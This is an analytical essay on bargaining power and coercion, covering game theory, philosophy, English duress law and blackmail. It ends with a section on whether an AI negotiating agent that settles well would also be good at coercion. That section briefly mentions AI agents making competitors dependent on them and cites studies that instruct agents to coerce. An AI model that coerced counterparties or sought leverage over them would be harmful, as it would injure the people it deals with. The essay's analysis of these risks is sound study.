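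The equal-gains rule predicts how two bargainers will settle, but it is a poor guide to whether the settlement is fair. Suppose the hiker values her life at $1 million and the bottle is worth almost nothing to the seller. At a price of $1,000, she gains $999,000 and he gains about $1,000. If fairness required an equal division of the gains, she would be exploiting him at that price, and a fair price would be about $500,000.

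Nash's solution also takes the parties' starting positions as given, however they arose. In another example from the same entry, a burglar has emptied a tourist's hotel room, and she must sell her phone at once for cash. She will accept $100, the only buyer she can find would pay $200, and the solution puts the price at $150. With more time, she might have sold the phone for as much as $1,000.

Wertheimer's own measure, set out in 1996, was the price the goods would fetch in a hypothetical competitive market, where neither side is under undue pressure or knows more than the other. John Locke had a similar idea in 1661. He thought a merchant could charge more for corn in a town near famine than in one with normal supplies, since the higher price was the going rate there. But he thought it would be unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that usually sells for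 £100, just because the captain has to pay.

The market standard has its own problems. Someone who has left her lunch at home will pay more for a sandwich, and that doesn't seem unfair. Profiting from knowing more than one's customers, as universities do, isn't always unfair either. One response is to count only pressure with an unjust source, since the higher price looks worse if a thief stole her lunch.

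Judges have faced Locke's problem. In *The Port Caledonia and the Anna* (1903), a ship's captain in an emergency had to accept an extortionate price from the captain of a tug. The court drastically reduced the tug's claim, as Lord Hodge recounts in the UK Supreme Court's *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021). In the American case *Spreckels v. The Jessomene* (1891), a ship's master agreed to pay a tug $12,000. The tug's side argued that the ship had been in great danger, with her chains likely to break and rocks close by. The judge replied that, if so, the master had consented only because the tug's captain threatened to leave without helping, and his consent was not binding.

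Whether such a tug captain coerces or exploits the people on board depends on whether he has a duty to save them. If he does, sailing away would leave them worse off than they ought to be, so his proposal is a threat, and they have no reasonable alternative to accepting it. If he has no such duty, his proposal is an offer that takes unfair advantage of their need. The judge in *The Jessomene* spoke of "compulsion," which suggests coercion. But the remedy in the English case fits exploitation better, because the court reduced the price instead of leaving the tug unpaid. Lord Hodge warned that the salvage rules may be peculiar to maritime law, so they are weak evidence of how judges would treat a merchant on land.

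### Objections to the baseline

One objection to a moral baseline is that it is circular. On Wertheimer's account, we can't tell whether the shop wrongs the supplier by threatening to end a side contract until we know whether the supplier has a right to have the contract continue. Once we know that, we already know whether ending it would be wrong, and calling the threat "coercive" adds nothing. People who disagree about property and employment will also disagree about who is coercing whom, and the theory can't settle their dispute because each side puts its own view of rights into the baseline.

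A defender can reply that the word "coercion" is still useful. The right explains why the threat is wrong, and the finding of coercion explains what follows, for example that a contract doesn't bind or that the victim deserves no blame. That seems a fair answer for a court, which can use existing law to determine who has which rights, but it helps much less where the rights are in dispute.

Most people would say that a police officer who threatens a burglar with arrest coerces him and is right to do so. A moral baseline also has the odd implication that the officer has made no threat and coerced nobody, because he does not propose to make the burglar worse off than the burglar ought to be.

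Some philosophers have tried to explain coercion by the pressure on the victim, without using a baseline. Frankfurt held that a coercive threat arouses a desire to avoid the penalty so strong that the victim acts on it whether or not she thinks it reasonable. But a tempting enough offer could also overpower someone, so on this view offers can coerce too. Joel Feinberg required less than an irresistible desire, but his account has a similar consequence. His account also implies that someone terrified of pats on the back could be coerced by the threat of one. Few others have followed Frankfurt in requiring an overpowered will, since many robbery victims think clearly and hand over the money because it is sensible to do so.

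David Zimmerman argued in another way that offers can be coercive. Suppose a destitute person on an island has only one possible employer, who offers a wage barely enough to live on. Taking the job is better than starving. But if she is stuck there because the employer prevents anyone from building boats, Zimmerman would compare the wage with the life she could have had without that interference, and by that standard the offer is coercive. If the employer had nothing to do with her being stranded, he might be exploiting her but would not be coercing her.

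Anderson suspects that this disagreement is largely verbal. The coercion, if there is any, lies in stopping the boats, and making the wage offer is merely a way to benefit from it. One can then keep the rule that only threats coerce, and add that people sometimes use coercion to build the bargaining position from which they later make offers. Joan McGregor held more broadly that superior bargaining power, however it arose, can itself be coercive if the weaker party depends on the stronger, and the stronger can determine whether the weaker suffers some serious evil and takes advantage of this. Robert Hale had gone further still and regarded all market bargaining as coercive.

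Anderson's own proposal returns to the older tradition. In *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, Anderson (2010) criticises the habit, which he traces to Nozick, of defining coercion by the pressure a threat puts on someone's will. He defines it instead as an agent's use of its ability to enforce its decisions about how others will act, by force, violence or the threat of them. On this account, police officers as well as robbers can coerce, and whether either is justified is a separate question. The account also excludes most economic pressure, which McGregor would consider a serious omission.

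### Economic duress in English law

Times Travel was a small family firm in Birmingham that sold almost nothing except tickets to Pakistan on Pakistan International Airlines, the only airline flying there direct from Britain. Many travel agents believed the airline owed them commission, and some sued. On 14 September 2012 the airline gave its British agents notice that their contracts would end on 31 October, and offered them new ones. Three days later it cut Times Travel's fortnightly allocation from 300 tickets to 60, which would soon have put the firm out of business. The airline was legally entitled to do both. In September it also refused to let one of the firm's directors take away a draft of the new contract to study and show to a lawyer. On 24 September Times Travel signed the new contract, giving up its claims to past commission.

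Times Travel later asked the courts to set the new contract aside for economic duress. To succeed, a claimant must show that the other side applied illegitimate pressure, that the pressure caused the claimant to sign, and that the claimant had no reasonable alternative. The first and third requirements closely resemble Wertheimer's two tests. Both sides accepted that the airline's pressure had caused Times Travel to sign and had left it no reasonable alternative. They disagreed only about whether the pressure was illegitimate, given that the airline had threatened nothing unlawful.

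The trial judge ruled for Times Travel. He also found that the airline had owed the largest part of the commission, a claim later put at about £1.2 million before interest, but had genuinely believed it did not. The Court of Appeal reversed his decision because it thought a lawful threat could amount to duress only if the airline had made its demand in bad faith. In August 2021 all five judges of the UK Supreme Court dismissed Times Travel's appeal.

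The judges agreed that a lawful threat can sometimes be duress. Earlier courts had referred to "illegitimate" pressure and not only to unlawful pressure, and had set aside several contracts because of lawful threats. The crime of blackmail also covers threats to do lawful things. But the judges disagreed about how far the doctrine extends.

Lord Hodge, with whom three of the others agreed, found only two kinds of case in which English courts had given relief. In the first, someone exploits knowledge of a crime. In the 1860s, a bank discovered that a man had forged his father's signature, and its representatives implied to the father that his son could face transportation for life. The father took on the debt and mortgaged his property to secure it, and the House of Lords held the agreement invalid. In the second, someone who already faces a legal claim uses reprehensible means to leave the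 claimant with little choice. The owners of a ship called the *Cenk K* broke a contract to carry scrap metal to China. They assured their customers that they would provide another ship and pay full compensation, so the customers did not look for one themselves. When it was too late to look, the owners offered a replacement only if the customers gave up their claims.

Lord Burrows would have gone further and found duress when a firm demands that another waive a claim against it, does not genuinely believe it has a defence, and has deliberately made the other more vulnerable to the demand. The airline had deliberately made Times Travel more vulnerable by cutting its tickets, so in his view Times Travel lost only because the airline believed that it owed nothing.

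Lord Hodge held that Times Travel would have lost even if the airline had known it owed the money. He called the cut in tickets "a hard-nosed exercise of monopoly power." English law has no general duty of good faith in making contracts and no doctrine against unequal bargaining power, so a monopolist may demand a large payment before it will deal with someone. He could see no principle that would let it demand the payment but not the waiver. He also thought bad faith would be hard to prove, and that judges should leave restraining monopolists to Parliament.

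His argument makes the law more predictable, and firms that bargain every day have good reason to want that. But under it, a company that knows it owes a debt can sometimes escape the debt by threatening to stop dealing with the creditor. Lord Burrows's rule would apply to that company but not to ordinary hard bargaining. It seems closer to what most people mean by extortion, though it would matter only where someone could prove what the company knew.

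Other jurisdictions have put the boundary elsewhere. The Court of Appeal of New South Wales rejected lawful-act duress altogether, leaving weaker parties to rely on the doctrines of undue influence and unconscionable dealing. In the United States, an influential restatement of contract law treats a threat as improper if it breaches the duty of good faith under an existing contract with the recipient. In New Zealand, a man who owned 6.2 per cent of a company refused to join the sale of it until the other two shareholders paid him considerably more than his proportionate share. The court let him keep the money, saying that he could act in his own interest even if this was "unexpected and ungenerous."

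### The blackmail puzzle

Someone with an embarrassing photograph of a politician can usually send it to a newspaper legally. They can also legally ask the politician for £10,000. But asking for the money in return for not sending the photograph is a crime. Legal writers call this the paradox of blackmail. It is hard to explain why combining two legal acts should be a crime, though the rule contains no contradiction.

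Britain's Theft Act 1968 defines blackmail as an unwarranted demand with menaces, made for gain or to cause someone a loss. A demand is unwarranted unless the person making it believes that he has reasonable grounds for it and that the menaces are a proper way to reinforce it. The test is therefore subjective, and the definition doesn't include an account of what makes a threat improper.

The puzzle is awkward for anyone who uses rights to decide what counts as a threat. If the politician has no right to keep the photograph out of the newspapers, publishing it would leave him no worse off than he ought to be, so on Wertheimer's account there is no threat. The puzzle is equally awkward for the view that a coercive threat is wrong when it would be wrong to carry it out, which Mitchell Berman developed from an idea of Vinit Haksar's.

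In *Unraveling the Paradox of Blackmail* (1984), James Lindgren answered that the blackmailer bargains with leverage that belongs to somebody else. A man who witnesses a burglary and asks the burglar to pay for his silence is using the police's leverage. If he instead demands money from a husband by threatening to tell the man's wife about an affair, he is using the wife's. By contrast, a customer who threatens to sue a shop unless it refunds her is using leverage from her own dispute, which she is free to bargain with. The theory explains why someone may demand money by threatening a lawsuit but not by threatening to go to the police, and it fits the case of the bank that threatened to have the forger prosecuted.

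Walter Block, a prominent opponent of criminalising blackmail, objected that the third party often has no right to the information. Philosophical Disquisitions (2012) presents this as his main criticism of Lindgren. Newspaper readers, for example, are not entitled to hear about an actor's illness, however curious they are, so someone who sells the actor silence takes nothing that belongs to them. This leaves a serious gap in Lindgren's account, because many of the most familiar cases of blackmail are of this kind. Libertarians who share Block's view would legalise the sale of silence and punish only threats to do something unlawful, such as killing the actor or burning down his house.

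Westen (2012), in *Why the Paradox of Blackmail Is So Hard to Resolve*, explains the remaining cases by the threatener's purpose. People tend to think that someone who acts in order to cause harm is culpable, even if he reasonably believes that the harm is the lesser evil. They would therefore condemn a blackmailer who would publish the photograph only to hurt the politician, but not a reporter who publishes it to inform voters. Westen argues that this is why lawmakers keep punishing such cases, and he expects them to continue until someone persuades them that they are misapplying an otherwise sound idea about motive.

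The shop would be in the same position if it learned that the supplier had been cheating on its taxes and said, "Leave me 7, or I will tell the tax office." A report would cost the supplier 5 in fines and the shop 1 in disrupted deliveries, so the payoffs are the same as in the original threat. The shop has a right to make the report, and perhaps a duty to. On Lindgren's account, selling its silence is still wrong, because that leverage belongs to the tax office.

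### Three moves by the shop

Suppose first that the shop hears the supplier's terms, declines them and leaves, so the supplier gets 0. The shop has made no demand, so it has not coerced the supplier under any account of coercion that requires a threat or an offer. It might still have done wrong if it owed the supplier a deal, as a tug captain might owe a rope to the crew of a sinking ship.

Now suppose that the supplier has no other buyer and the shop says, "Take 1, or I leave." Finally, suppose the shop says, "Take 3, or I'll have your van wrecked." The damage would cost the supplier 5.

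| Account | Shop simply leaves | "Take 1, or I leave" | "Take 3, or I'll have your van wrecked" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick | Not coercion | An offer between strangers; a threat if the supplier could count on better terms | Coercion, if the supplier gives in |
| Wertheimer | Not coercion | Not coercion, but perhaps exploitation | Coercion, if the supplier has no reasonable alternative |
| Anderson's enforcement approach | Not coercion | Not coercion | Coercion |
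| English law | Lawful | Very rarely duress | An unlawful threat |

The verdict on the threat to the van is almost the same on every view. Wertheimer would add that a supplier with a reasonable alternative was not coerced, even though the threat was wrongful.

The accounts differ over the threat to leave. Suppose the shop has bought from the supplier every month for years on terms worth 5. The supplier now expects those terms and would much rather keep them, but has no right to them. Under Nozick's rule, the predictive baseline therefore applies, and the shop has made a threat. By that standard, every customer who asks for a better price would be a potential coercer, which seems a good reason to prefer Frankfurt's or Wertheimer's baseline here. Wertheimer could still object to the price. If the supplier would get terms worth 3 in a competitive market, an offer of 1 takes unfair advantage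 of its lack of alternatives.

The result can also change if the shop threatens to end a profitable side contract instead of wrecking a van, even if the supplier would still lose 5 and the shop 1. On Nozick's rule this is still a threat, because the supplier expected and wanted the contract to continue. On Wertheimer's rule it is not a threat, provided the shop was free to end the contract, and an English court would probably call it hard bargaining. If the shop instead threatened to break the contract before it had run out, the threatened act would be unlawful. Such threats are the main example of economic duress in the English cases.

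The case is harder if another shop had been willing to give the supplier terms worth 3, and the first shop bought that rival before saying, "Take 1, or I leave." The supplier's fallback is now 0, so accepting 1 is an improvement. If the purchase violated nobody's rights, Wertheimer's account and English law would probably treat the proposal as they did before. Zimmerman could call the offer coercive because the supplier would have had 3 if the shop had not interfered. McGregor would ask how badly the supplier needs the deal and whether the shop is taking advantage of that need, regardless of how the supplier lost its other buyer.

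## The view that power lies in control of the alternatives

According to a third view of bargaining, what each side gets depends on what it can fall back on if they fail to agree. Whoever controls those alternatives has the power, whether or not anyone makes a threat. For example, if a shop buys its supplier's only other customer, the supplier will probably settle for less than it would have before, even though the shop has made no threat or commitment.

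### Choosing the disagreement point

Nash's first theory took the disagreement point as given. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended it to situations in which the parties can threaten each other. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, summarise his game in two stages. Each side first chooses, without knowing the other's choice, what it will do if the talks fail, and the two choices together fix the disagreement point. The parties then divide the gains from that point by Nash's original solution. Both know in advance how the gains will be divided, so each chooses its fallback action to improve its final share.

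If the gains are in money and the parties can divide them freely, the original solution is the equal-gains rule. Collecting its terms, with S for the largest total and d for the disagreement payoffs, gives

A's share = ½S + ½ × [d(A) − d(B)]

B's share = ½S − ½ × [d(A) − d(B)].

The shop's plans for a breakdown don't change S. They can affect only the gap between the two disagreement payoffs, which the shop wants as large as possible and the supplier wants as small as possible. Whatever one side gains in this contest the other loses, and John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite contest of this kind has a definite value, which each side can secure on average whatever the other does. If D is the value of this contest, the shop gets half the total plus half of D, and the supplier gets half the total minus half of D. Kohlberg and Neyman (2017), in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, credit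 this simple form of Nash's result to the mathematician Lloyd Shapley.

In the running example, only the shop has a choice. The gap is 0 if it would do nothing after a breakdown and −1 − (−5) = 4 if it would do the harm. It therefore chooses to do the harm if talks break down, which moves the split from 5/5 to 7/3. The total stays at 10 because the firms agree and the harm never happens.

The harm is worth threatening because it costs the supplier 4 more than it costs the shop. If it cost the shop 3 instead of 1, the gap would be 2 and the split 6/4. If it cost the shop 5 or more, the shop would gain nothing by threatening it. Schelling would disagree, since his driver could get his way by threatening to ram his new car into an old one. But that driver commits himself first and leaves the other to avoid the crash, whereas Nash's bargainers commit at the same time and then share equally whatever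 they save by agreeing.

Suppose the supplier can also threaten to spread complaints that would cost the shop 3 and the supplier 1. If both firms carried out their threats, the shop would end up with −4 and the supplier with −6. The gap is now 2, so the supplier's share rises from 3 to 4, even though neither firm actually harms the other.

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, reach the same answer by splitting a game into two games. In the first, the players are a team, and each gets the average of their two payoffs. In the second, they are pure opponents, and each gets half the difference between its own payoff and the other's. Kalai and Kalai add the best result in the first game to the value of the second and call the sum the "coco value," short for cooperative-competitive.

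In their example, two hot-dog vendors choose each day between a beach with 200 customers and an airport with 80. One makes $3 per customer and the other $1, and they share the customers equally if they go to the same place. Without an agreement, both go to the beach and earn $300 and $100. They would earn the most together if the $3 vendor had the beach and the other went to the airport, for a total of $680, or $340 each if split equally. In the contest over the difference between their earnings, both stay on the beach, where the $3 vendor is $200 ahead. Half of that lead is added to the $3 vendor's equal share and subtracted from the other's, so the final payoffs are $440 and $240. The $3 vendor therefore earns $600 at the beach and pays the other $160 to go to the airport.

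The $1 vendor has made no threat in Schelling's sense. She would stay on the beach if the talks failed, because she earns $100 there and only $80 at the airport. Her ability to get in the way is still worth $140 a day to her.

A player's strength also depends on how far ahead of the other player it can finish, not only on what it can secure for itself. In one of Kohlberg and Neyman's examples, neither of two players can guarantee itself more than 0, and the possible outcomes are symmetric between them. But one player can always finish 1 ahead of the other, so the solution gives that player 2 of the 3 they have to share.

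### Spoilers and regulators

Kohlberg and Neyman extend the theory to many players by asking how every possible group would do in a contest against everyone else. They are interested in "spoilers," people whose power to block something makes their positions valuable, such as a small lender who can hold up a company's rescue.

Suppose a large number of people will each earn 1 if a regulator approves a project, and nothing otherwise. The regulator forms an alliance with a fraction x of them. If x is more than half, the alliance does best to approve the project, and finishes ahead of everyone else by a fraction 2x − 1 of the total output. If x is less than half, it does best to block the project, which leaves the gap at 0. The average gap over all values of x is one quarter, so the regulator's position is worth about a quarter of everything the others could produce.

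A single regulator's position is worth 25 per cent of the output, and adding a second regulator can raise or lower that figure. If both must approve, their positions together are worth 42 per cent. If applicants need the approval of only one, the two positions together are worth 8.5 per cent, because each regulator is an alternative to the other. Punishment also lowers the value. If a single regulator faces an expected penalty equal to a fraction c of the lost output for blocking the project without good reason, the value of the position is multiplied by (1 − c)². A penalty of half the lost output would reduce it from 25 per cent to about 6.

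These figures measure the temptation to demand bribes, not the amount officials collect. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021) acknowledge in the published version of their paper that economists have seldom used the theory. Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, find that all the major theories of bargaining with threats give the same answer for two players who know each other's payoffs and can pay each other. This agreement is reassuring about the mathematics, but the theories also share an assumption that many real threats do not meet.

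### Whether the threats bind

At a seminar in honour of Nash's Nobel prize, published as *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (1994), the economist John Harsanyi explained that the players in Nash's co-operative games can make both enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats. The shop gets 7 only if it cannot change its mind after a refusal. Nash's theory therefore shows what a threat is worth once it is credible, but doesn't explain how to make it credible, which is Schelling's problem.

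Abreu and Pearce offer a partial answer. In their model, two equally patient parties bargain over many rounds, and how they treat each other before they agree affects their payoffs. Each party has a small chance of being a stubborn type, who announces a way of bargaining and never departs from it. Ordinary bargainers gain by imitating such types, and each then waits for the other to concede. As the chance of real stubbornness shrinks towards zero, a bargainer can secure almost exactly the share that Nash's theory gives it by asking for that share in every round, refusing anything less, and carrying out Nash's threat while it waits.

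In the running example, the shop would demand 7 and do the harm every week until the supplier accepted 3, so the supplier would not have to guess whether the shop was serious. Abreu and Pearce, in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, argue that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in repeated dealings like these than in Nash's single encounter.

Their answer still depends on enforceable agreements. Once the supplier accepts, a contract settles everything that follows. Without such contracts, a vast range of outcomes is possible, even if some bargainers may be stubborn. A union and an employer can sign a contract to end a strike, and two governments can sign a treaty to end a tariff war. But the shop can hardly sell the supplier an enforceable promise not to wreck its van, because no court would uphold the sale. The model therefore fits lawful pressure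 better than extortion.

### Outside options

So far the supplier has had nobody else to deal with. Suppose another buyer would give it terms worth 6. If we treat the 6 as its disagreement payoff, the equal-gains rule gives the supplier 6 + ½ × (10 − 6) = 8.

In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) call this use of outside options naive. Their alternative, the outside option principle, treats leaving as a decision the supplier would have to make. Without the other buyer, the firms would settle at 5 each. The supplier would turn down 5 for an offer of 6 elsewhere, so the shop has to match that offer. At 6 the supplier has no reason to leave, so the shop does not have to pay more and the supplier gets 6.

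By this reasoning, an offer of 3 changes nothing. The supplier can say it will leave unless it gets 6.5, but both firms know it would not give up 5 to take 3.

| What the other buyer would pay | Supplier's share under the outside option principle | Supplier's share if the option is its disagreement payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No other buyer | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 8 |
| 9 | 9 | 9.5 |

The two rules differ on how much the shop would gain by getting rid of the other buyer. If that buyer would have paid 6, getting rid of it leaves the supplier with 5, so the shop gains 1 under the outside option principle and 3 under the other rule. If the buyer would have paid only 3, the shop gains nothing under the outside option principle, and any money it spent on getting rid of the buyer would be wasted.

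Under the principle, hurting the supplier is also no longer equivalent to having another source worth 4, as it is under the equal-gains rule. Such a source is useless to a shop that would get 5 anyway. Anything that affects the parties while they are talking, such as a slowdown at work or a weekly act of sabotage, can still change the split, and a party can use it without walking out.

Binmore and colleagues tested both rules in an experiment in which people bargained with outside options, and the outside option principle predicted well compared with the conventional rule. In *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, Kahn and Murnighan (1993) later varied several conditions at once, including the outside options, the cost of delay and the chance that the talks would end. Their results largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions. People without an outside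 option demanded more than predicted, people with one seemed to expect this, and the outcomes were often inefficient. Behaviour did shift in the predicted direction when the predictions changed, so the theory predicts the direction of an outside option's effect better than its size.

Sometimes an outside option even hurts the person who has it. Wickelgren's *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining* models a seller who doesn't know how much the buyer values the goods. A buyer who values them little normally shows this by taking a long time to reply. If the seller can break off and sell on the open market, such a buyer can't safely wait as long, so the seller learns less from a delay. Buyers who value the goods highly then no longer accept immediately, which leaves the seller worse off than without the option.

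### Power as dependence

The sociologist Richard Emerson also located power in the alternatives, but he needed no rule for dividing money. In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), he objected to studies that ranked the people in a town by power, as if it were a personal trait. Someone who dominates one person may defer to another, so calling her powerful means little unless we say over whom.

Emerson defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance by B that A could overcome, and set it equal to B's dependence on A. That dependence rises with how much B wants something A can provide, and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere. For example, a loan agency has power over a house builder to the extent that he wants to build and cannot borrow elsewhere.

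In one of Emerson's examples, two children have only each other to play with. They depend on each other equally and take turns. Then a third child moves into the neighbourhood and makes friends with only the first. The first child now has someone else to play with, and Emerson predicted that he would slowly come to dominate the second, who would find himself saying "yes" more often. This can happen without any of the children understanding it or making a threat.

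Equal dependence does not mean that nobody has power. The shop and the supplier each lose 5 if the deal collapses, so each can demand a good deal of the other. Emerson called the difference between A's power over B and B's power over A the power advantage, and thought that a large one tends to set off changes that reduce it. If the shop has the advantage, there are four ways for it to shrink:

- The supplier comes to care less about the shop's business.
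- The supplier finds other buyers.
- The shop comes to care more about what the supplier provides, which among people can include praise and status.
- The shop loses its other sources, for example because its suppliers join together and deal with it as one.

Emerson saw the last of these in the history of trade unions. He distinguished all four from what he called cost reduction, in which the weaker side makes complying less painful. A supplier that cuts its own costs until it can survive on a share of 3 is under less strain, but it is just as vulnerable to the shop's next demand.

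He cited two experiments in support. People conformed more to a group the more they wanted what it offered, and less the more readily other groups accepted them. Both findings fit the theory, though they come from small groups, not markets. Emerson left the question of how the two sources of dependence combine to later research. This leaves a gap where the outside option principle is most surprising. In Emerson's terms, a supplier with an offer of 3 elsewhere depends less on the shop than one with no other offer, but the principle predicts that it will get no better a deal.

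### Hale on property and markets

Emerson took it for granted that a lender can refuse to lend. The American lawyer and economist Robert Hale had asked forty years earlier where such abilities come from. *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (Hale, 1923) reviewed a textbook by Thomas Nixon Carver, who wanted the government to stop private people from compelling one another and otherwise to leave most economic matters alone. Hale replied that Carver's system was full of compulsion, much of which the government itself supplied.

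He begins with the point that the law protects property by forbidding everyone else to use an owner's goods, even peacefully, without the owner's consent. The owner can choose whether to lift this ban and can charge for lifting it. Someone who pays five cents for a bag of peanuts is paying to be released from a legal duty not to eat them.

A worker with no money has more at stake. Property law forbids him to eat any existing food, because all of it belongs to someone, even though no law forbids eating itself. He can't grow his own food or make goods to sell, because the land and machinery have owners too. To get around these restrictions he needs money, which he can get only by working on some employer's terms. Hale concluded that the law coerces him into wage labour under threat of starvation.

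Hale thought workers and customers could also coerce employers, because they can refuse to work or buy. An employer who pays more than bare subsistence often does so because he is afraid of losing his workers, and in Hale's terms they have then coerced him. Hale wrote, "Income is the price paid for not using one's coercive weapons." He thought that what Carver called a worker's "productivity" was a measure of the worker's power to coerce, since it was the output an employer would lose if that worker left and a marginal one took over.

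Hale knew that people don't normally talk this way. They usually call it a promise when someone asks for money to do something helpful, and a threat when someone asks for money to refrain from something harmful. But suppose a driver tells a man, "Pay me a thousand dollars, and I will take care to stop my car when I meet you on the road." Stopping is helpful, yet most people would call this a threat because the driver already has a duty to stop. Hale inferred that the ordinary word "coercion" contains a judgment about what people owe each other, and he saw in it much the same circularity that critics later found in moral baselines. He therefore preferred to use the word neutrally, and insisted that calling an act coercive does not condemn it.

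Critics answer that "coercion" means nothing if it covers both wages and ransom. An article in Mises Daily makes a similar complaint about the economist Friedrich Hayek, who counted some nagging as coercion. It argues that nagging differs in kind from physical violence because a husband or wife is free to leave. That is a fair point about most marriages, but it depends on how good the alternative is, which is what Hale and Emerson thought mattered. A wife with no money and nowhere to go is free to leave only in a formal sense.

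The critics are right that Hale's usage has a drawback. We would still need to explain why robbery should be a crime and asking for higher pay should not, but without the word people normally use to mark the difference. Readers also tend to take the word as a condemnation, even in Hale's sense. According to *Are Markets Coercive?*, an essay on Hale's present-day followers, both progressive legal scholars and some conservative critics of liberalism now quote him to indict capitalism, which he explicitly declined to do.

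Hale's account of where bargaining power comes from does not depend on the word. The shop and the supplier each have a disagreement payoff of 0 partly because the law lets the shop refuse to stock the supplier's goods and lets the supplier refuse to sell them to the shop. A legislature could change those payoffs without changing any contract. Hale mentions taxing the owners of strong "weapons" to benefit people with weak ones, or allowing owners to use theirs only if they charge low prices or pay high wages.

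### Three ways to change the fallbacks

A shop that wants better terms can improve its own alternatives, remove the supplier's alternatives, or acquire the means to harm the supplier. The table uses the outside option principle for the first two methods and, for the third, Nash's assumption that the shop must carry out its threat if the two sides don't reach an agreement.

| What the shop does | What the supplier gets without a deal | Split (shop/supplier) |
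|---|---|---|
| Finds another source worth 6 to it | Stays at 0 | From 5/5 to 6/4 |
| Buys the rival that would have paid the supplier 6 | Falls from 6 to 0 | From 4/6 to 5/5 |
| Acquires the means to do the harm | Falls from 0 to −5 | From 5/5 to 7/3 |

The total is 10 in every case, and the shop gains as much by finding another source as by buying the rival, so you can't tell from its profits which it did. But a supplier that walks away gets the same as before if the shop has only found another source, and less if the shop has bought the rival or acquired the means to harm the supplier.

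Only those two give the shop leverage over the supplier, and they are the clear cases of power-seeking in the narrow sense. Emerson's definitions support the distinction. Finding another source makes the shop less dependent on the supplier, which reduces the supplier's power over the shop. The supplier needs the shop as much as before, so the shop's power over it is unchanged. Buying the rival makes the supplier more dependent on the shop, which increases the shop's power over it.

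In Carlsmith's broad sense, power is whatever helps with many different goals, so spare suppliers and savings count as power too. But this definition is of little use in judging how someone negotiates, because it puts a household's savings account and a protection racket in the same category.

In one respect, gaining the means to harm people is more serious than gaining a monopoly. A monopolist can push people down only to what they would have without it, and has no power over anyone who doesn't want its goods. For example, a supplier that has lost its other buyers can still shut down and get 0. Someone who can wreck vans has power over every firm that owns one, including firms that never wanted to do business with him, and they can't escape by refusing to deal with him.

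Leverage can come from powers that do not look threatening, such as a regulator's power to approve or the ability to decide where a long interaction goes next. *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (2023) describes a method of dividing gains in games that move from one situation to another. Under this method, a player who can steer the game towards valuable situations may get a larger share, even though no group of players could threaten the rest over the game as a whole.

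The shop can also make the supplier more dependent on it. If it persuades the supplier to build a machine that is useful only for the shop's orders, the supplier's alternatives get worse even though every other buyer is still there. An AI agent could do something similar by becoming the sole source of what its competitors need. Such arrangements are hard to judge from outside, because the machine may also make the deal more valuable for both firms. The shop may have proposed it only for that reason, but the supplier becomes just as dependent either way.

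Looking for a better alternative is ordinary prudence, and an account that called it domination would condemn anyone who asks for a second quotation. It is also how the weaker side usually restores the balance, and finding other buyers is on Emerson's list of ways to do so. People can still resent it. Morita and Servátka (2014) ran an experiment in which a seller could invest in an outside option to improve his bargaining position. Standard theory predicts that the investment will benefit the seller. Morita and Servátka expected buyers who saw the investment as opportunistic to be less generous, and their results broadly supported this.

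Securing alternatives as a precaution can also give a bargainer control over others when the alternatives are scarce. In a town with three wholesalers, a shop can protect itself against a breakdown with any one of them by opening an account with each. Signing all three to exclusive contracts would protect the shop a little better, but would also force every other shop in town to come to it for goods.

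## Whether one skill serves both settlement and coercion

Suppose the shop leaves its negotiating to an AI system, and the system reliably gets good terms by means nobody objects to. The suppliers who deal with it would like to know whether it must also be good at coercion. "Must" could mean at least three things here:

- Logical entailment: being good at settling includes being good at coercing, as being good at arithmetic includes being good at subtraction. A single system that settled well and could not coerce would refute this.
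- Shared ability: the two tasks draw on the same underlying skills, so a system that has learned to settle needs little more in order to coerce. A violinist picks up the viola quickly for the same sort of reason.
- Correlation in trained systems: the systems that developers actually build tend to be good at both or at neither. This could be true even if the tasks had little in common, because a generally capable model may be better at all sorts of unrelated things.

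All three claims are about ability, which is separate from willingness. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, instructed AI agents to persuade, deceive or coerce other agents, and found coercion harder to elicit than the other two. But an agent's refusal to coerce is little evidence of how well it would do so if it tried. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) similarly separates an agent's motives for cooperating from the means that make cooperation easier, such as reputation systems. Ability matters even when a system is unwilling to coerce, because new instructions or further training might change that.

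### The case for one skill

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) sets out a research agenda on how AI could help people and machines make each other better off. In one of its examples, a car wants to cross several lanes of busy traffic. Another car would make room for it, but only if the first commits to moving on and not staying in the other's lane. To cooperate, the cars need some understanding of each other's aims, a way to communicate and a way to make a promise the other can rely on.

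Dafoe and colleagues point out that each of these abilities also helps with coercion. An agent that understands others knows their weaknesses. Where interests partly conflict, an agent that learns to communicate has to learn how to get others to believe its messages and how to tell when theirs are dishonest, and both skills help a coercer. Commitment makes both promises and threats credible. The shop would use all three abilities both to agree on the weekly deliveries that raise the value of the deal from 10 to 12 and to extort a share of 7.

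| Ability | Agreeing on weekly deliveries | Extorting a share of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Working out what the supplier would save on storage | Working out what the harm would cost the supplier |
| Communication | Getting the supplier to believe the shop's own figures | Getting the supplier to believe that the harm will follow a refusal |
| Commitment | Guaranteeing a year of orders | Arranging a forfeit for backing down |

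*Back-fire Risks*, part of the Cooperative AI Foundation's course for newcomers to the field, also counts punishment among the abilities that can serve good or harmful ends. Social norms need somebody to punish the people who break them, so an agent that could never punish anyone would be of limited use in keeping others honest. The Foundation concludes that essentially every ability to influence others is "dual-use" in this way.

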